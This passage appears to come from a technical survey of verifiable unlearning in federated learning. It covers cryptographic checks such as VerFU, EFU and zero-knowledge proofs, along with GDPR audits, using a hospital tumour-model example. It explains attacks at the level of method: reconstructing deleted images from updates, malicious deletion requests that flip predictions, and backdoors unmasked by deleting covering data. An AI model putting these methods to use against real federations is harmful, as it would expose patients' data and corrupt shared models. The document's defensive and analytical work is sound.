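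A homomorphic hash can be used to check a sum without seeing the numbers in it. Multiplying the hashes of several updates gives the hash of their sum. For example, if the hash of $x$ is $2^x$, updates of 3 and 5 have hashes 8 and 32, and their product is 256, which is $2^8$. Real schemes use arithmetic in which nobody knows how to recover an update from its hash or find two updates with the same hash. The check covers only the addition, so participants must trust one another to have hashed their real updates.

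A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Given published commitments to a dataset and a model, a coordinator could prove, for example, that it knows the dataset and that a certain training program turns it into the model. It translates the computation into millions of simple equations and proves that it has a solution to all of them. Participants then have to trust the cryptography and the program instead of the coordinator. Some proof systems require secret numbers during set-up, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

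Trusted hardware is a processor with an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor signs a report that identifies the program it has loaded. Trusted hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the program runs at almost normal speed, and Google uses it in its newer keyboard training. But participants have to trust the manufacturer, and attackers may be able to infer secrets from timing or power consumption. Nguyen and colleagues add that the report shows which program started, but not that it ran to the end without interference. They also consider the protected memory of most current hardware too small for large models.

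### Checking a subtraction

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, combine commitments with homomorphic hashes. Their protocol, VerFU, is meant for devices that train a model through a coordinator on a drone and often move out of its range. It works as follows:

1. During training, every device keeps a running total of the updates it has sent.
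2. When a device wants to leave, it hashes its total, while the remaining devices hash their new updates for that round. All of them send commitments to these hashes to the coordinator, which passes the commitments on to everyone.
3. The leaving device encrypts its total and the others encrypt their updates. The encryption lets the coordinator add and subtract the numbers without reading them.
4. The coordinator adds up the remaining devices' updates, subtracts the leaving device's total and publishes the encrypted result, which the devices decrypt.
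5. The devices open their commitments. The leaving device checks that the hashes are the ones to which the others had committed, combines them and compares the outcome with the hash of the published result.

If $a$ is the result, $v_i$ the new update of a remaining device and $c_j$ the total of a leaving one, the final check is

$$h(a)=\frac{\prod_{i\ \text{stays}}h(v_i)}{\prod_{j\ \text{leaves}}h(c_j)}$$

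Because the devices commit to their hashes before the coordinator publishes anything, nobody can adjust the hashes afterwards to fit a false result.

In the toy model, the parameter stood at 2.25 after two rounds, and C had sent updates of 4.5 and 3.75, a total of 8.25. In round three, A and B each send −1.125. If the coordinator doesn't subtract C's total, it publishes −2.25, the hashes don't match and C finds out. If it does subtract the total, it publishes −10.5. A third of this takes the parameter from 2.25 to −1.25, and C accepts the removal, even though retraining would have given 0.

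The check therefore confirms that the coordinator subtracted exactly what C had sent. C's influence on the earlier updates of A and B is still in the model, and no check of the sum can detect it. A and B would bring the parameter back to 0 if they trained for long enough, but VerFU doesn't verify that training. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points after a removal and recovered within two to four rounds. They did not test whether the departed devices still influenced the model, so their experiments don't settle how much influence remains in a real network.

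Xu and colleagues assume that all devices are honest, and their protocol depends on this. The protocol does not check the leaver's total against the updates the leaver sent in earlier rounds, so a hostile device could make the coordinator subtract something else. Homomorphic hashes would allow this check, since the hashes of the earlier updates multiply to the hash of their total. All devices also share one decryption key, so any device could expose everyone's updates by passing the key to the coordinator.

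A dishonest coordinator could also exploit a gap in the check. Only the leaving devices run it, so the coordinator could send them the correct result and send everyone else a result with nothing subtracted. The remaining devices could close this gap by publishing the hash of the result they received.

### An update that the coordinator cannot leave out

VerFU helps a participant detect that the coordinator has skipped a removal. *EFU* (Mohammadi, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2025) aims to make skipping impossible. It builds on methods, such as Halimi and colleagues', in which the departing participant calculates the unlearning update itself, and it encrypts that update with functional encryption.

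Unlike an ordinary decryption key, which reveals a whole message, a functional key reveals only the result of one agreed calculation, in this case the sum of all updates in a particular round. Every participant supplies a share of the key, and the combined key works only for the complete sum. If the coordinator leaves out the departing hospital's update, it cannot decrypt anything and loses the whole round.

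The unlearning update should be indistinguishable from the others, because all encrypted updates have the same format and size. The departing participant raises the loss on its forget data. To avoid conspicuous changes in the model, it also trains on slightly altered copies of those data with random wrong labels, which keeps the model's internal features stable, and it limits changes to parameters that matter little for the forget data.

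Encrypting millions of parameters would be slow, so each participant sorts them into 64 groups of similar values and encrypts only the group averages, leaving the list that assigns parameters to groups unencrypted. Mohammadi and colleagues' proof that nobody can tell the two kinds of update apart covers the averages but not this list.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested EFU with image models as large as ViT-B/32, a widely used vision transformer. With a smaller network and ten participants, the model recognised 13.1% of new photographs from a class it was supposed to forget, compared with 13.7% after retraining. It recognised 92.4% of the other photographs, compared with 94.8% after retraining. When they removed individual records, which is what a patient would want, they reported only accuracy on retained data, so the paper contains no evidence that the model forgot those records. They acknowledge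 that they cannot give an exact guarantee.

The encryption forces the coordinator to include the update, but the coordinator could still discard the resulting model and go back to the previous version. If accuracy on one class collapsed between two rounds, it would have a good idea of what had happened, even if it couldn't tell who was responsible. Mohammadi and colleagues assume a coordinator that is curious but otherwise follows the protocol.

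Secrecy also makes it harder to comply with the law, because a controller that doesn't know about a deletion request cannot delete old checkpoints or notify those who received earlier versions. EFU might suit a phone owner who distrusts the company running the coordinator, but the departing hospital would do better to make its request openly.

### Proving which data the model came from

Neither protocol covers the original training. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, set out to prove which records a model came from and that a deleted record is no longer among them. In their scheme, one operator holds everybody's data:

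1. The operator starts with an empty dataset and a model that an agreed program generates. It publishes commitments to both.
2. Each time it trains on new records, it publishes new commitments and a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed training program produced the new model from these records and the previous state.
3. When somebody requests deletion, the operator runs an agreed unlearning program. It moves the hash of the record from a list of training records to a list of deleted ones, and proves that it has done all this correctly.
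4. The person receives a proof that the record is on the deleted list. Every later proof must also show that this list has lost no entries and has none in common with the training list, so the operator cannot quietly add the same record again.

The list of deletions is a hash chain, in which each new hash also depends on the previous one. Removing an old entry would change every hash after it.

Eisenhofer and colleagues define security as a game. A cheating operator wins if it deletes a record, later puts it back into the training data, and still produces valid proofs at every step. They prove that the operator's probability of winning is negligible if the hash function and the proof system are secure.

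This definition concerns the list of training records. Whether a deleted record still influences the model depends on the agreed unlearning program. One of the three programs that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested only subtracts the updates calculated from the deleted record, so the operator could supply a valid proof for a model with the same defect as our toy model. The proof establishes that the operator removed the record's influence only when the agreed program is retraining, and even then there are exceptions.

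A truthful proof that the operator used only permitted data does not rule out forging, in which the operator picks batches of that data to reproduce the deleted record's effect. *zkUnlearner* prevents this by having a verifiable random function pick the batches, so the operator cannot influence the choice and anyone can check it. It also gives every record a hidden switch. Setting the switch to zero removes the record from all calculations without changing the dataset's size, so outsiders don't learn which records the operator deleted or how many.

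Ten hospitals could not use either scheme as it stands, because no single party has all the scans. Each hospital would have to prove its own training in every round, and the coordinator would have to prove that it averaged the results correctly.

### What the proofs cost

Eisenhofer and colleagues took four and a half minutes to prove the training of a linear model on 100 records with ten features each. Proving that they had retrained it without ten of the records took another five minutes. Proofs for the programs that need less computation took 2 minutes 18 seconds for subtraction and 53 seconds for gradient ascent. Proving the training of their largest model took 24 minutes. That model was a neural network with four hidden neurons and about 50 parameters, whereas the prostate network has 7.6 million.

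Proof systems have improved since then, but according to *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025), proving even moderate training still takes orders of magnitude more computation than proving a single output. Newer schemes for large models therefore prove less. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), somebody who has adapted a model to their own data proves to the model's provider that they have applied a prescribed correction to the adapted model, which stays secret.

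In its most recent version, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, *ZK-APEX* reports that generating a proof for a vision transformer takes about two hours and less than 0.7 GB of memory, and that the proof is about 400 MB. According to the paper, this is more than ten million times as fast as verification based on retraining, which by that ratio would take over 2,000 years. The paper also reports that the correction recovered about 70% of the original accuracy of a language model with 125 million parameters.

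| Scheme | What it proves | Largest model with reported results | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Training and removal on committed data | Network with four hidden neurons | 24 minutes to prove training on 100 records |
| VerFU | One correct subtraction | LeNet, a small image classifier | 12–14 seconds of checking, about 2,000 seconds of encryption and decryption |
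| EFU | Inclusion of every update in the sum | ViT-B/32 | Less traffic than ordinary training, because of the compression |
| ZK-APEX | One prescribed correction | Vision transformer | About 2 hours per proof |

Xu and colleagues compare VerFU with a zero-knowledge proof of training, which took 1,831 seconds to verify on handwritten digits, while VerFU took 11.5 seconds. But the two methods do different tasks, since a proof of training links the entire model to its data, whereas VerFU checks one sum.

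The nine remaining hospitals may have adapted the shared model to their own scanners, which the other schemes do not address. With ZK-APEX, the coordinator could send them a correction and ask each hospital to prove that it applied the correction, without revealing its adapted model. The proof would not establish that the correction removes enough of the deleted data's influence.

### Who verifies what

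In a federation, the departing hospital is not the only party with something to check. Nguyen and colleagues' framework, VeriFUL, sets out who should prove what to whom:

| Party | What it may have to prove | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Departing participant | That it unlearned only the data in its request, if it does the unlearning itself | That its data's influence is gone and the others followed the procedure |
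| Remaining participants | That they calculated their updates correctly | That their own contributions are intact |
| Coordinator | That it ran the agreed removal method | Any unlearning done by the departing participant |
| Outside auditor | Nothing | The other parties' proofs, logs and test results |

The framework has three goals besides complete removal and a correctly executed procedure. Removal should be timely, judged against the GDPR's one-month limit. It should be exclusive, leaving other participants' contributions intact. It should also be reversible, in case someone withdraws a request.

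Nguyen and colleagues recognise that these goals can conflict. For exclusivity, they suggest that the model's accuracy for each remaining participant should change by no more than about half a percentage point. When Mora and colleagues retrained their prostate model without one provider, it lost 3.8 points, so a correct removal could easily fail this test.

Reversibility is even harder to reconcile with erasure. Nguyen and colleagues suggest restoring the earlier model within 30 minutes and comparing hashes to confirm that it is identical. This requires someone to keep the earlier model, including everything it learned from the patient. That may be reasonable for their example of an education platform whose users opt in and out, but not for the patient's deletion request. For healthcare, they recommend prioritising complete removal and a provable procedure over speed. They have not built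 or tested the framework, which they illustrate with a consortium of hospitals.

### Duplicates, old copies and false commitments

Even the most thorough scheme, Eisenhofer and colleagues' with retraining, cannot prove that every copy of a record has been deleted. Suppose two hospitals supply the same scan. Each record includes an identifier for the person or organisation that supplied it, so the two copies have different hashes. The operator can delete one and truthfully prove that it is no longer in the training data, while still training the model on the other. A cheating operator could create such a copy under an invented name. Changing a single pixel would also produce a new hash.

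Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open. A public log of all new records would help find exact copies of the deleted record, but an honest participant may well have the same record or a similar one. *zkUnlearner* goes further and requires the operator to compare the deleted record's effect on the model with that of the other records in each batch, treating those with nearly the same effect as suspicious. For common tumours, this check would presumably also flag scans of other patients.

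None of these proofs can rule out a secret copy of the old model, because they cover only the model to which the coordinator has committed. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat the use of the latest model and the secure erasure of old data as problems separate from the proof itself. A zero-knowledge proof can partly solve the first by showing that a particular tumour outline came from the committed model, and a clinic could demand such a proof with every result. But all ten hospitals have received earlier versions of the shared model, and none can prove that it has deleted its copies.

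The operator could commit to a dataset that omits the patient's scans, train on the scans anyway, and later "prove" their absence. The proof of training is meant to prevent this by requiring that the committed data actually produce the committed model. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention that participants could save time by trusting the initial training and requiring proof only for removals, but the false commitment would then go undetected.

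The proof of training also has to start from a model that was not trained on the patient's scans. Many federations begin with a model that somebody else has already trained, as Mohammadi and colleagues did in their experiments. If that earlier training included the patient's scans, a proof covering only the federation's own rounds would be correct, but the scans would still influence the model. No cryptographic method can establish that a hospital's committed scans are real scans of real patients, or that the hospital has listed all of them under the right names.

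### Deletion logs on a ledger

The commitments, proofs and requests have to be kept where no party can alter them later. Nguyen and colleagues propose a permissioned blockchain, a ledger that only approved members can use and that several of them maintain together. It would record each deletion request, who carried it out, the method and its settings, and the outcome. Models and updates would stay in encrypted storage elsewhere, with only their hashes on the ledger. This makes later tampering evident, but an entry could still have been false when it was recorded.

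If nobody can alter a log, nobody can delete entries from it either. This is not a problem for an entry about a departing hospital, but an entry about a patient's request may be personal data if her hospital, or anyone else using reasonable means, can link it to her. It could reveal that she had a brain tumour and asked for her scans to be removed. In draft guidelines on blockchain from April 2025, the EDPB advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data-protection principles. It also said that technical impossibility does not excuse non-compliance with the GDPR.

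Storing only hashes reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that hashes reveal nothing about the underlying records as long as there are too many possible records to try them all. But somebody who already has the patient's scan and identifier can calculate the hash and look for it in the list of deleted records. Adding a secret random number before hashing would prevent this, and destroying that number later would make the entry meaningless. But then nobody could use the list to detect that the same scan had returned to the training data, which is the reason for keeping the list.

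The ten hospitals could avoid most of this by keeping patients' requests in an ordinary database with a fixed deletion date. The ledger would then need only one entry for each batch of removals, containing hashes of the old model, the new model and the proof that connects them.

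## Attacks that exploit deletion requests

The schemes above protect people against a coordinator that skips a removal, but removal itself can reveal the deleted data to the coordinator or an auditor. A dishonest participant can also choose its deletions so that the model makes mistakes afterwards. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack in simulations, mostly with small images.

### Why removal can reveal the deleted data

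When a hospital trains on 2,000 scans, its update mixes the influence of all of them. An update that removes one patient's six scans depends mainly on those six, so it reveals much more about each scan.

The simplest example is a model that multiplies each pixel of an image by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant $b$. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients for an image $x$ are

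$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=e\,x\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=e$$

where $w$ stands for the weights and $e$ is the amount by which the prediction is off. Anyone who divides the first gradient by the second gets the image. If an image has two pixels with the values 3 and 5, and the prediction is off by 2, the gradients are 6, 10 and 2, and dividing 6 and 10 by 2 gives back 3 and 5. Many removal methods raise the loss instead of lowering it, which reverses every sign, but the ratio stays the same. It also stays the same whatever the step size.

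Deleting several images together hides them better. If the participant also deletes an image with pixels 1 and 4, for which the prediction is off by −1, the gradients add up to 5, 6 and 1. The division now gives 5 and 6, which matches neither image.

In deep networks, simple division is rarely enough, so attackers search for the image instead. They start with random noise, calculate the update it would have caused as a training image, and adjust its pixels until the calculated update resembles the real one.

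Even without an unlearning update, two versions of a model can reveal the deleted data. In the toy federation, the parameter settles at 3, the average of 0, 0 and 9. After retraining without C, it is 0. Anyone who knows that there were three equal participants can calculate 3 × 3 − 2 × 0 = 9, which is C's target value. Exact removal doesn't prevent this, because the calculation relies on the second model being correct. In a real network, random variation in training and the other participants' reactions obscure the difference.

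### What a coordinator can reconstruct

*DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2025) studies a coordinator that follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. The coordinator has access to each participant's individual update and to the number and labels of the images that participant is deleting, but not to the removal method used.

An earlier attack, designed for centralised training, failed because the attacker didn't know the unlearning method. Some methods raise the loss on the forget data and lower it on retained data at the same time, so the update reflects both. DRAUN therefore searches for two sets of images, one deleted and one retained. It simulates a method that uses only the forget data and another that uses both, and follows whichever matches the real update better. The retained images don't have to be accurate, because they are only used to account for the part of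 the update that the deleted images don't.

Lamri and colleagues simulated 100 participants with two collections of small colour photographs and two of handwritten characters. They measured the structural similarity between each reconstruction and its original, where 1 means identical. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, DRAUN scored 0.84 against Halimi and colleagues' removal method, and the earlier attack scored 0.85. Against two methods that also use retained data, DRAUN scored 0.61 and 0.64, while the earlier attack scored about 0. DRAUN therefore works against more methods than the earlier attack, which already exposed participants who only raised the loss on their own data.

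These scores are averages over ten images, each deleted on its own. Lamri and colleagues also tried batches of up to 128 images, and reconstruction quality fell as the batches grew. Reconstructions of four colour photographs were noisy but still showed some of the originals' features. Larger networks and several passes through the forget data also made reconstruction harder. Six scans are few enough to be worrying, although a medical scan has far more pixels than the test images, which are at most 32 by 32.

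*DRAGD* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares a participant's gradients before and after deletion. The coordinator first reconstructs the images that the participant kept. It then holds these fixed and searches for the additional images that would produce the earlier gradient. In the main test with handwritten digits, 12 of 16 images were deleted. DRAGD scored 0.49 for similarity, compared with 0.22 for an older attack.

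DRAGD failed to recover deleted photographs of faces. A second version that started from public pictures instead of noise scored 0.88. But Ju and colleagues don't report how similar the public faces already were to the deleted ones, so it is unclear how much the gradients contributed.

The attack must first reconstruct the retained images, which is a severe limitation. Reconstruction worked almost perfectly for four images of digits, but the patient's hospital would retain 1,994 scans.

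The attack in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) requires a coordinator that has recorded every update. It combines a participant's updates from the original training, subtracts those sent during the removal, and searches for images that fit the difference. In the main test, each participant had eight images and deleted one, and the coordinator could reconstruct the deleted image fairly clearly. When participants had 256 images, the attack still worked against an approximate removal method. After full retraining, it produced a clear picture for only one of the four participants shown. Removing whole participants was safer still, since the attack recovered only blurred fragments from a participant with eight images.

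If a federation removes a whole class, Zhou and Zhu can also tell which one, because that class's parameters change the most in the model's last layer. They identified the removed classes in every case when up to three of ten were removed, and in 80% of cases when four were. The calculation needs only the two versions of the model, so any hospital that has both could do it.

### What an auditor can reconstruct from proofs

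In *Verifiably Forgotten?*, Zhang and colleagues examined the gradient-difference proofs described earlier, which an auditor accepts if every difference is short enough. In their attack, IGF, the auditor computes the gradients of its own images on the old and new models and trains a network to reproduce each image from its gradient difference. It then applies the network to the differences it received from the participant to reconstruct the participant's images.

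IGF reconstructed images from a deletion of 1,000 images, far more than the other attacks could handle. It could do this because the proof contains a separate difference for each deleted image, so the participant effectively gives the auditor 1,000 single-image updates.

Although Zhang and colleagues call the auditor honest but curious, it has to collude with the coordinator to obtain gradients for its own images on both models. It needs several thousand images for the best results, but they don't have to resemble the deleted ones closely. When the auditor trained on images from entirely different categories, the mean squared error rose only from 0.021 to 0.026.

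On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report that IGF cut reconstruction error by over 88% compared with the earlier attack on centralised unlearning. In the test after full retraining, the error was 0.021 for IGF and 0.233 for the earlier attack. This comparison probably overstates IGF's advantage, because Zhang and colleagues copied the second figure from the earlier paper instead of repeating the experiment, and the two papers seem to use different pixel scales. The earlier attack's signal-to-noise ratio of 13.2 decibels corresponds to an error of about 0.05 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as IGF's appear to. On that scale, IGF cut the error by somewhat more than half.

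The paper also claims an improvement of about 33% on a measure meant to reflect how similar two pictures look to people, but its figures show IGF doing 4% better after retraining and 14% worse after approximate removal. With a deeper network, IGF's squared error rose to between 0.04 and 0.06. A plain picture in the collection's average colour would score about 0.06, so these reconstructions can't have contained much detail. The attack is still a good reason not to send anyone a gradient difference for each record.

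| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker needs | Images deleted in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAUN | Coordinator | The unlearning update, and the number and labels of the deleted images | Mostly 1, at most 128 |
| DRAGD | Coordinator | The participant's gradients before and after deletion | 12 of 16 in the main test |
| Zhou and Zhu's attack | Coordinator | All the participant's updates from training and removal, and the labels | 1 to 4, or a participant with 1 to 8 |
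| IGF | Auditor | One gradient difference per deleted image, its own images, and their gradients on both models | 1,000 |

### What the defences cost

The obvious defence is to make the update less precise, either by adding random noise or by leaving out its smallest components. Zhou and Zhu tested both on CIFAR-10, where the undefended model was 84.1% accurate. Adding enough noise to hide most of the deleted image's features reduced accuracy to 76.4%, and leaving out 60% of the components reduced it to 72.3%. Lamri and colleagues also found that both defences reduced accuracy too much to be practical. This loss is hard to avoid because the coordinator adds the update to the shared model, and some of the information that reveals the deleted images is also needed to remove them.

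A proof is different, since nobody adds it to the model. Ordinary noise was nevertheless a poor defence against IGF. Leaving out 90% of each difference raised the error only from 0.021 to 0.022, and adding noise raised it to 0.030. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose rotating the difference. If $g$ is the true difference and $r$ a random vector, the participant removes the part of $r$ that points along $g$ and then stretches or shrinks the rest to the length of $g$:

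$$r_{\perp}=r-\frac{r\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\qquad\qquad g'=\lVert g\rVert\,\frac{r_{\perp}}{\lVert r_{\perp}\rVert}$$

Suppose $g$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $r$ is (1, 0). Removing the part of $r$ along $g$ leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. Stretching this to length 5 gives (4, −3), which is at a right angle to the true difference $g$. The auditor can still check the length, but IGF produces only noise because it relies on the direction.

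The paper's printed formula omits the stretching. Without it, a vector for a network with about 270,000 parameters would have a length of about 519 regardless of the true difference, making the auditor's check meaningless. With the stretching, the defence does not reduce accuracy, but the participant could just as well send the length as a single number.

Rotation can't protect an unlearning update, because the update has to point in the right direction to remove anything. Secure aggregation is more useful, because DRAUN, DRAGD, and Zhou and Zhu's attack on individual images all need one participant's updates or gradients. A coordinator that sees only the sum over ten hospitals would first have to separate out that hospital's contribution. For this protection to work, the removal must take place in an ordinary round with the other hospitals, not in a special round for one.

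In methods such as NoT, the departing participant sends nothing, so there is no unlearning update to attack. Anyone with the models from before and after the deletion could still compare them, but differential privacy in the original training would limit what they learned. If the second model was retrained independently, it doesn't depend on the patient's scans, so the comparison reveals no more about her than the original model's privacy guarantee already allows. That guarantee doesn't cover an unlearning update or a proof calculated from her scans.

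### Requests that make the model err

A dishonest participant can also use a deletion request to change what the model predicts for somebody else. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several banks that train a credit-rating model together. One bank wants a rival's customer with a good rating to receive a bad one.

The attacking bank searches its own training records for those that most influence the model's prediction for this customer. It then asks the federation to delete versions of these records that it has altered to resemble the customer's more closely. When the federation complies, the model loses more of what it learned about such customers than it would after a genuine request, and the prediction changes.

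Chen and colleagues tested the attack with two removal methods, including FedEraser, and four ways of combining updates. The table shows how often the model was wrong about the targets, averaged over all eight pairings.

| Data | Ordinary removal, evenly spread data | Attack, evenly spread data | Attack, unevenly spread data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 8% | 91% | 70% |
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 84% | 49% |
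| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4% | 93% | 84% |

The individual results are all multiples of 5%, so each is probably based on about 20 targets. Average accuracy on other data fell by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack. Three of the four methods for combining updates were designed to withstand malicious participants, but they made little difference.

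According to Chen and colleagues, the attack can succeed 80% of the time with malicious requests to delete 0.3% of the data. For a hospital with 2,000 scans, that would be six scans, as many as our patient wants removed. The size of a request is therefore a poor indicator of whether it is malicious.

The attacker needs no access to other participants' models or training data, but it must know the target's features well enough to imitate them. A bank might know a good deal about a former customer, but a hospital would need something close to a copy of another hospital's scan.

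Chen and colleagues noticed that the attackers' updates were larger than other participants' in the early rounds, so as a defence they propose that the coordinator shrink unusually large updates, for example to a tenth of their size. But a genuine request to remove rare and influential scans could also produce a large update. Shrinking that update would give the least complete removal to the patient whose scans the model had memorised most strongly.

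A better defence would be to check that the data were in the training set. As Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BadFU*, FedMUA's altered records may never have been there. If participants had cryptographically committed to their datasets before training, an attacker could not show that an altered record matched its commitment. The coordinator would still need assurance that the participant had calculated its update only from the committed record.

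### Faults that surface after an honest removal

In BadFU, the participant asks only for the deletion of data it actually trained on. Before training, it adds two kinds of examples to its data. One kind trains the model to give a chosen wrong answer when an input contains a hidden mark, called a trigger. The other kind, the covering data, counteracts this, so the finished model behaves normally. The participant later requests the deletion of the covering data, and the trigger then takes effect.

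Lu and colleagues describe a hospital that makes a diagnostic model classify its own marked X-rays as low-risk, for instance to avoid scrutiny from insurers. They report that the attack worked with several forms of federated training and removal methods. It needs only one malicious participant, but they assume a small federation in which each participant has data from only a few classes. A specialised hospital that supplies most of the examples of one disease would be well placed to carry it out.

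Better removal methods don't prevent this attack. The retained data includes the examples with the hidden mark but not those that counteracted them, so a reference model retrained on that data has the fault too. A removal method that matched the reference exactly would reproduce the fault, and a cryptographic proof would still confirm that the coordinator had carried out the removal correctly. An incomplete removal might instead leave some of the protection in place.

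Commitments don't help either, because every deleted record was in the training set. The other hospitals could test the new model before using it, but they don't know which mark to test for. Removing all of the participant's data would stop the attack, because it would remove the marked examples along with the covering data.

### Sabotage by those who stay

The participants who remain can also attack a removal. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called BadUnlearn, on a federation that has expelled some saboteurs and is rebuilding its model without them. Whenever the coordinator asks for new updates, saboteurs who are still members send ones designed to pull the model back towards the sabotaged version.

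Wang and colleagues simulated 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, training a classifier of handwritten digits. After those 20 were expelled, a fifth of the remaining 80 attacked the rebuilding of the model. By default, the attackers knew everyone's updates and how the coordinator combined them. This is a strong assumption, although Wang and colleagues also define weaker attackers.

Rebuilding the model without contacting any participants would keep the saboteurs out, but the resulting model isn't usable. A model rebuilt only from the honest participants' saved updates misclassified 85–90% of the digits, about as many as random guessing would, compared with 5–7% for a model retrained from scratch. The saved updates failed for the same reason that subtraction fails in the toy model.

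Wang and colleagues' defence, UnlearnGuard, uses the saved updates to predict what each participant would send now. The coordinator accepts a prediction if it is no further from the participant's recent saved updates than those are from one another. It asks for a real update only when a prediction fails this test, which gives saboteurs fewer opportunities to interfere. Wang and colleagues report that BadUnlearn corrupted existing methods but not UnlearnGuard. They also prove that the result stays close to a retrained model if the loss is strongly convex and the coordinator detected every malicious participant during the original training.

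A second version of UnlearnGuard also checks the direction of the prediction, but the printed test has the wrong sign. It sets an upper limit on how similar the prediction may be to earlier updates, so a prediction that pointed the opposite way would pass. This is probably a misprint, though the formula would give no protection if implemented literally.

BadUnlearn would also harm anyone who had asked for erasure, because keeping the new model close to the old one preserves the influence of the deleted data, whether or not the attacker intends this.

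### Why the coordinator can't simply screen requests

A federation could screen deletion requests for malicious ones before acting on them. Its members can agree by contract on checks and waiting periods for a departing hospital's request. But Article 17 of the GDPR, which governs patients' requests, contains no exception for requests that might harm a model. Article 12(5) allows a controller to refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the controller has to demonstrate that they are. A request to delete six genuine training records does not appear to be either, even if the update looks unusual.

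The controller can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is requesting deletion. This would make it harder for a hospital to invent patients in order to delete covering data. But the coordinator would then learn the names of real patients, which federated training is meant to keep inside the hospital.

Inspecting the data or the updates causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues' defence requires the coordinator to see each participant's update, and UnlearnGuard requires an archive of them. A coordinator with that access has most of what it needs to run DRAUN. If the federation hides the updates with secure aggregation, or hides the requests as EFU does, the coordinator can no longer look for suspicious ones. Protecting against a curious coordinator therefore makes it harder to protect the model against a malicious participant.

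Trusted hardware could ease this conflict by checking the updates and revealing to the coordinator only whether they passed. It would not make the check more reliable, because an unusual update could still come from a saboteur or from a patient with a rare tumour, and BadFU's deletions may not look unusual.

Each participant could also test the new model on its own data without sharing the data. A bank could compare its customers' ratings before and after a removal and investigate any that changed. This might catch FedMUA, whose effect disappears in an average. But ordinary removal also changes some predictions, as it did for up to 8% of the targets in Chen and colleagues' tests, so a bank with thousands of customers could face hundreds of false alarms.

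Instead of refusing a suspicious request, the federation can grant it in full and retrain on only the other nine hospitals' scans. The right to erasure entitles a patient to have her data removed, but it does not oblige the federation to keep using the rest of her hospital's data. Retraining without that hospital's data defeats BadFU, and it also defeats FedMUA because nobody uses the manipulated update.

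If the suspicion is wrong, an honest hospital loses its place in the model, and the model may become less accurate for patients like that hospital's. Hospitals would also have a reason to discourage patients from requesting deletion, since each request they passed on could put their membership at risk. A federation that adopts this rule should therefore require evidence beyond the request itself, such as a record that doesn't match its commitment.

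## What an auditor could verify

Suppose the ten hospitals retrain their tumour model without one patient's six scans, and her hospital writes to tell her it has erased her data. If she doubts this and complains to the supervisory authority, an auditor has to check the hospital's statement. The statement combines at least seven claims about different parties and different times, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Even a flawless proof of retraining doesn't show that every clinic has stopped using the old model.

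| Claim | Best available evidence | Access the auditor needs | Whom the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federation trained on these six scans | A commitment to every scan from before training | The six scans, before the hospital deletes them | The hospital, to have listed all of her scans |
| The hospital deleted its training copies | Deletion logs and a search of storage and backups | The hospital's systems | The hospital, to have disclosed every place it stores data |
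| Stored updates and old checkpoints are gone | An inventory that matches the deletion logs | Storage at the coordinator and all ten hospitals | Everyone who ever held a copy |
| The removal procedure ran on the right inputs | A zero-knowledge proof for tiny models, otherwise repeated training rounds | The proof, or each hospital's training computer and retained scans | Each hospital, for the rounds that nobody repeats |
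| The new model meets a stated bound | A mathematical proof whose assumptions hold | Program code, settings and the source of any random noise | Whoever generated the noise |
| The new model replaced the old one everywhere | A register of recipients and hashes of the models in use | Live systems at every hospital and product maker | Recipients, not to use a second copy |
| The scans did not re-enter training later | A block on her records that the hospital applies before every run | Later training lists at all hospitals | Any other hospital that has treated her |

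Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a federation could accept a removal if an auditor scores it at least 90 out of 100. A single score is a poor way to assess these claims, because a federation that did everything correctly except replace the model at one hospital might well score above 90, even though that hospital would still be using a model trained on the patient's scans.

The first claim is worth checking because the easiest way for a hospital to refuse a request is to say it never trained on her scans and so has nothing to remove from the model. The claim about a bound matters mainly for certified methods. After full retraining, the auditor can establish that the removal is exact by confirming the inputs and the starting model. For approximate methods, Grasshoff and colleagues point out that controllers have no standard mechanism for verifying the result, so the auditor can only report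 test scores.

### An audit with ordinary logs

Suppose the auditor arrives four months after the request and finds the records that a well-run hospital keeps anyway. They include a list of the 2,000 scans the hospital used for training, six of which carry the patient's number. The hospital wrote the list and could have changed it, but honest mistakes are more likely. The patient may have a second number from an emergency admission, or an engineer may have saved cropped copies of her scans under new file names. The auditor can look for such mistakes by comparing the list with the hospital's imaging archive, which a different department usually runs.

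The hospital's archive may still contain the patient's original scans. Many countries require hospitals to keep medical records for years, and Article 17 of the GDPR does not override that requirement. In that case, "deleted" can refer only to the copies the hospital made for training, and the hospital should make this clear in its letter to the patient.

The coordinator's log records that the hospital trained on 2,000 scans the first time and 1,994 the second. This fits the hospital's account, but the numbers would be the same if it had removed six scans of the wrong patient. An auditor could catch that mistake by comparing the two training lists, since the second should lack only the six scans of the patient who requested deletion. Neither list shows which files the training program actually read.

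The coordinator can show the auditor its deletion log and backup schedule for old updates and checkpoints. If it overwrites its backups every 90 days, copies of old checkpoints should be gone from the backups within 90 days of deletion, but a copy on an engineer's laptop would not appear in any log.

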